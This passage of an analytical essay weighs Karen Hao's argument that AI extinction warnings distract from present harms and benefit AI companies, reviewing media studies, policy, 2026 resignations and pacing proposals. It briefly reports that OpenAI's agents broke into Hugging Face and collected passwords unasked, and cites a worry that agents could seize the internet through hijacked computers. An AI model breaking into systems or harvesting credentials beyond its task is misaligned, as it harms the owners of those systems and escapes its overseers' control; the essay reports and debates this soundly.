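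Hao could still find some support in these figures, because environmental harm appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, or about 300, compared with nearly 1,200 on existential risk. The gap was widest in right-leaning outlets, where 9.1% of articles covered existential risk and 0.7% covered environmental harm, though the outlets' politics probably explains both numbers better than distraction does. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same researchers, found that when American outlets covered the safety of AI systems, those on the right concentrated on mass harm or extinction and those on the left on unreliable chatbots.

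Neither study shows that coverage of extinction displaces coverage of other harms. To show this, a study would have to find that coverage of other harms fell, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, as coverage of extinction rose. The 27-country study also used an AI model to sort the articles, and the researchers dropped the categories it sorted badly, including structure and power, the category closest to Hao's own subject.

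Data centres have since become a bigger political issue. A 2026 interview by the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi describes American populist anger about AI as mostly taking the form of protests and votes against data centres. Warnings of extinction have therefore not kept data centres out of politics, if that was their purpose.

### Money and policy in 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher posted a broader test on a discussion forum for effective altruists. The post used five kinds of evidence to examine whether present harms received less attention after warnings of extinction dominated the news that spring. The researcher admitted being closer to the people who worry about extinction, as the forum generally is.

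The first was policy. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Hao complained that policies driven by existential risk had been "stapled on" to the order, but this implies that they were added to the rules she liked and didn't replace them. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November was better evidence for her side, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

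Google searches for critics who focus on present harms, and for their organisations, mostly held steady or rose. In a statistical model, searches about extinction had little detectable effect on most of them, though the author conceded that the model probably left out other causes. The critics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and follower counts jumped for three of them, including Whittaker. Some of those followers may have been interested in the dispute about extinction rather than in data workers.

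Early funding figures were encouraging. The Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timeline. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so awards made in 2023 are weak evidence about the effects of a debate that took off that spring. It's also unclear what these groups would have received without the debate.

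The last comparison was with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that concern about climate change distracts from habitat loss. The author doubted that this proved much, because hardly any environmentalists care only about near-term damage, so there are few people to make the complaint.

By the end, the author thought that arguing about the size of the risks would be more useful. If AI might kill everyone within decades, that risk deserves attention even if other causes get somewhat less, and if the chance is negligible it deserves almost none. This is a good point about attention, but it wouldn't settle Hao's complaint about power, because two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could still disagree about whether OpenAI should be the one to deal with it.

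### When the fear lost influence

If fear of extinction had been pushing present harms off the agenda, those harms should have received more attention when that fear lost influence in Washington. That doesn't seem to have happened in 2025. By May, Altman was warning senators about China rather than catastrophe. Congress was also considering a moratorium on state AI regulation, as Hendrix mentioned to Hao, and it would have blocked many state protections against present harms.

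Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* similarly predicts that a decline of the doomers would help accelerationists, who want AI developed quickly, more than the researchers who work on its immediate threats. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, notes that one accelerationist, the investor Marc Andreessen, already shared Whittaker's view that fears of extinction were unscientific. He concluded that everyone should build AI as fast as they could. The prediction can only be tested roughly, because the presidency also changed hands in 2025.

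European law doesn't fit the distraction claim well either. When the European Union amended its AI Act in 2026, it addressed a present harm by banning "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. That delay leaves people exposed to other harms for longer, but it has no obvious connection with extinction.

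### Who gets invited

Hao's best reply is that the policy agenda can change even if public concern doesn't, because officials hear from the people they invite. Some critics think this happened to Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they complained that he had mentioned data centres and labour only in asides at an event mainly about doom. One of them had asked around Washington and learned only that Sanders had at some point become convinced the doomers were right. That suggests he was persuaded rather than distracted, though the effect on data workers might be the same.

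*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of Hao's main example. It studies six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, starting with the one where Altman testified, and it supports her account of who took part. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21, so the industry's share was between about half and two-thirds. The other witnesses, who included professors, media executives and New Hampshire's secretary of state, were very different from the people Hao interviewed.

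However, Leach blames three ideas, rather than fear of extinction, for pushing present harms aside. Industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated the ideas that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must build it in keeping with American values. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause in development because a "gold rush" was under way. The belief that AI is unstoppable hurt both the people who feared extinction and those who wanted protection from present harms. The subcommittee later held hearings on journalism and election deepfakes, so Altman did not permanently turn its attention to the distant future.

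Leach describes themes but doesn't measure how much time each subject took, which researchers could do from the public transcripts. If Hao is right about Altman's testimony, senators should ask less about jobs, copyright and the environment after he raises future systems. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes a project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents on how thoroughly each covers 24 kinds of risk. To study the effect on legislation, researchers could compare those scores with records of who advised on each document.

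Timing alone would not establish cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT may have set off both the investment boom and the fear of extinction, in which case the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. It would be fairer to compare committees or countries that faced the same technology but took advice from different people. The most convincing evidence for Hao's argument would be a draft law that lost its protections for workers or communities after its drafters heard from people warning of extinction.

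## Do warnings of extinction serve the AI companies?

Fear of extinction could benefit AI companies even if it doesn't draw attention away from present harms. People who say it does may mean different things. Some think the companies don't believe their own warnings and issue them as marketing. Others accept that the warnings are sincere but think they help the companies by making the products look powerful and suggesting that only a few experts should control them. Still others point out that safety advocates and the people racing to build AGI start from the same beliefs and have often built the same companies.

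Hao thinks the warnings help the companies and that the two camps have a common origin, but she doesn't accuse the believers of faking their beliefs. She told Democracy Now! that "quasi-religious movements" had developed within Silicon Valley, and elsewhere she called the doomers "genuinely concerned". Sam Altman is a partial exception, because she suspects he chose OpenAI's mission partly to attract talent, but her argument doesn't depend on his motives.

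### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI for over two years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, and said that executives toned down their language for the press and were more frightened in private. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduced his posts the next morning.

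Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

Some prominent researchers backed them. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's future chief executive, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

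Fortune counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading companies since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up that phrase a few days after Coxon resigned. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

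1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law now makes that difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

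### Critics who accept that the fear is real

Richard Seymour wrote about these events in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he calls their warnings "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. On this view, warning that AI could destroy everybody makes it sound worth a vast investment, whatever the person giving the warning intends.

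Seymour also thinks the fear rests on a confusion. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that researchers who speak of its goals are only describing regularities in its output. He thinks people who predict catastrophe mistake those regularities for causes that can generate new goals, such as avoiding being switched off. He may be right about what goes on inside a model, but that does little to protect people from what the model does. OpenAI's agents collected passwords that nobody had asked them to collect, and the owners of those passwords were no better off if the agents had no goals in the full sense.

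Lennard declines to speculate about what the executives believe. She finds their timing suspicious because the warnings arrived just as Americans of different political views were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter, which both came in July, could also explain the timing.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, that the industry has trained the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. He suspects that the engineers now believe this myth themselves. Ball is most persuasive about expertise. Journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they build the technology, but building language models doesn't qualify anyone to forecast how a civilisation ends. Their posts are better evidence of what people inside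 the companies think than of how likely extinction is. Marcus (2026) draws this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, where he rejects extinction by 2030 as a fantasy but values Coxon's posts for what they show about thinking at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks warnings of extinction help to sell AI, "intentional or not" (Serazio 2026, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*). He jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He recalls that in March 2023 Musk and others called for a pause, and that investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry.

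None of these writers speaks for Hao. Seymour cites her book, but only for its account of how early backers of OpenAI such as Musk talked about extinction. Mahale's interview with her in The Caravan, *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction*, appeared on 28 August, eleven days before Coxon resigned. Her earlier statements come closest to Serazio's position, though she cares more about who gets to govern the software than about whether the warnings help sell it.

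### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist writers, answered the critics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He addresses "cynical commentators" in general. He says they claim that the companies talk about danger to hype their products, distract people from near-term harms, or get rules that shut out smaller competitors. He calls all of these stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

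The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He adds that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign on the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

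The survey shows that concern is common among researchers with no AI company to promote. It doesn't show that they are as concerned as company staff, because Alexander gives figures only for all respondents together. The two groups may well differ if Marks is right that concern rises with seniority at the companies. A researcher who chose 10% still thought catastrophe unlikely, and the question included outcomes in which humans survive but lose power. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. People who train AI systems have no special skill at predicting extinction, so their answers are much better evidence of their sincerity than of the risk.

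Hao could reply that academics aren't fully independent of the industry, but her comparison with climate science gives that reply little support. Oil companies had an obvious reason to want scientists to play down the danger of climate change. She would need a further argument to explain why AI companies would want academics to play up the danger of AI.

Former employees are stronger evidence of sincerity because some of them risked or gave up money for their opinions, which people don't usually do for a marketing campaign. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

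Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI and was warning on a podcast about an arms race in which developers would neglect safety. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that might eventually answer to an international body. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

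This almost rules out the idea that Amodei invented his fear to sell Claude. Hao's own reporting supports this, since she traces OpenAI's founding partly to Musk's fear of Google. But an early fear can still help a company founded later. In 2017 Amodei feared an arms race, and he now runs one of the leading companies in it, which is close to what Hao says happens to people who hold this belief.

His third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Oil companies do not advertise that their product might end civilisation, and AI is already unpopular. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings. This is weak evidence that the warnings hurt the companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet sold shares to the public and stocks fall for many reasons. Still, companies don't need to warn of extinction to attract money. LeCun's company is worth billions,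 and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, has grown enormously while its chief executive tells everyone to hurry.

Even a foolish plan could still benefit the companies, however, and Serazio's argument doesn't depend on their having a plan. To test it, one would have to find out whether customers and investors pay more after hearing that a company's products are dangerous. One could start by comparing Anthropic's contracts and valuations with those of similar companies that give no such warnings.

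David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar case to Canadian parliamentarians. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, he calls the claim that extinction warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false" because these concerns are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but thinks they are mostly desperate for somebody to step in and defuse the race. Like Alexander, he was answering the general charge rather than Hao. Their arguments show that people who accuse the believers of lying are very probably wrong, but Hao doesn't make that accusation, so most of her case is unaffected.

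### Who would gain from a slowdown

If sincere warnings benefit the companies, the benefit should appear in what the companies ask for. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but was "not worried enough to delay going public". He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors that it could compete for $30 trillion in revenue.

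Karpf is particularly doubtful about the outside evaluators. Banks have government supervisors working among their staff because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom an AI company lets in voluntarily has no such backing. He predicts that if the evaluators earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn, they will soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

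That is a good objection to voluntary evaluation, but Amodei also asked governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation. Karpf says both that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself and that he wants the government to impose Anthropic's practices on everyone. The second description is fairer, and also more worrying, because rules modelled on one company's existing practices are easiest for that company to follow.

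Amodei's essay provides some of the best evidence for Hao's argument. He promises that coordinated pacing would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all the developers slow down together, the leader keeps its lead, and Karpf thinks the leader is Anthropic. The proposal may still save lives even if it benefits Anthropic, but someone else should probably set the pace.

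Writers with very different politics make similar complaints. Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, thinks the extinction story leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit" (*The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, 2026). In the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands (*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*, 2026). This is very close to Hao's view, although a libertarian would hardly share her liking for regulation.

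The warnings haven't obviously brought the companies the control that these writers fear. Nvidia's chief executive said "Run as fast as you can" when Amodei repeated his call at a conference, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). A slowdown could mean fewer orders for chips, so the industry has no single interest for the warnings to serve. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. A week later, he appeared before reporters with AI executives, including Amodei, after a meeting at the White House. That meeting fits Hao's complaint that officials ask the companies what to do, but the heads of such large companies might have been invited whatever they said about extinction.

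A company's interests can also conflict with those of its own safety researchers. Alexander gives the example of Kokotajlo, an OpenAI employee who feared catastrophe. When he left, OpenAI wanted him to promise not to criticise it. The company dropped such clauses in May 2024 after the press reported on them.

At least until then, OpenAI did not want its former staff to criticise it in public. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm is simply good for business, but it fits a narrower version of Hao's argument. A company may benefit from general talk about a terrifying technology and still want to control the details, because a regulator would need those details to act without the company's help.

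### Building it first

People who fear AI provide the best support for Hao's claim that boomers and doomers share a belief and end up doing much the same thing. Before he founded Anthropic, Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. A writer on the effective altruists' forum had thought of him for years as a safety researcher and was surprised to learn from Hao's book how large his part had been. Seymour describes such founders as reasoning that if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will.

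The rationalists split over that reasoning in the autumn of 2026. Some wanted employees who think their company is endangering the world to quit at once and tell the press and governments why. This strategy is known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander opposed it. He would prefer a global pause, but as a fallback he wanted the more careful companies to be able to build very powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe.

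Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has admired Alexander since he was a teenager. In Vitalik (2026), *Contra Scott on SURA*, he compares the fallback with an openly domineering plan for American AI supremacy. He finds Alexander's version wiser in tone but thinks the two are "basically the exact same thing". In both, the good people must hurry to build dangerous AI before the bad people do. Hao had told Hendrix much the same about companies that each claim to be the only one that can be trusted with AI. Buterin reaches this conclusion without sharing her doubts about AGI, which suggests that her criticism of the race need not depend on them.

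The two plans still differ in practice, because somebody who would accept a global pause can be held to that if one becomes possible, while somebody who wants supremacy would refuse. But until governments agree on a pause, the same companies would keep developing AI under either plan.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too. Many campaigners agree. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) includes a photograph of a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco that July. These campaigners share the doomers' premise, but they don't want anyone to build AGI, let alone control it. Hao's description fits the founders of Anthropic much better than it fits the campaigners.

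However, the distance between the campaigners and the companies is fairly recent. *What just happened?*, a rationalist's criticism of the movement, says the movement hardly criticised AGI companies until lately and was reluctant to challenge powerful institutions at all. It blames an attitude it calls "pragmatic alignment", in which people accepted arguments about how to make AGI go well and almost never objected when others misused those arguments. Hao did most of her reporting on people at OpenAI during the period it describes.

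### Fearing the machines and their owners

Some writers think AI could be catastrophic *because* private companies control it. The title of *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, states a conclusion that the companies avoid drawing from their own warnings. The article leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, but says it clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the human future.

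Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, also fears catastrophe and criticizes corporate power. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, another writer has urged safety advocates to stop treating AI companies as public-minded advisers and to judge their lobbying as they would any other industry's.

This position is not open to the charge that fear of extinction serves the companies, because it gives them no special role in preventing extinction. Hao could also accept it without agreeing with the doomers that AGI is near. She would only have to believe that companies which say they might kill everyone have given the public another reason to take the decision away from them. She already wants people outside the companies to be able to stop a release. A campaigner who fears extinction and a Chilean activist who fears for the local water supply could both use that power,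 even if each thought the other was worried about the wrong thing.
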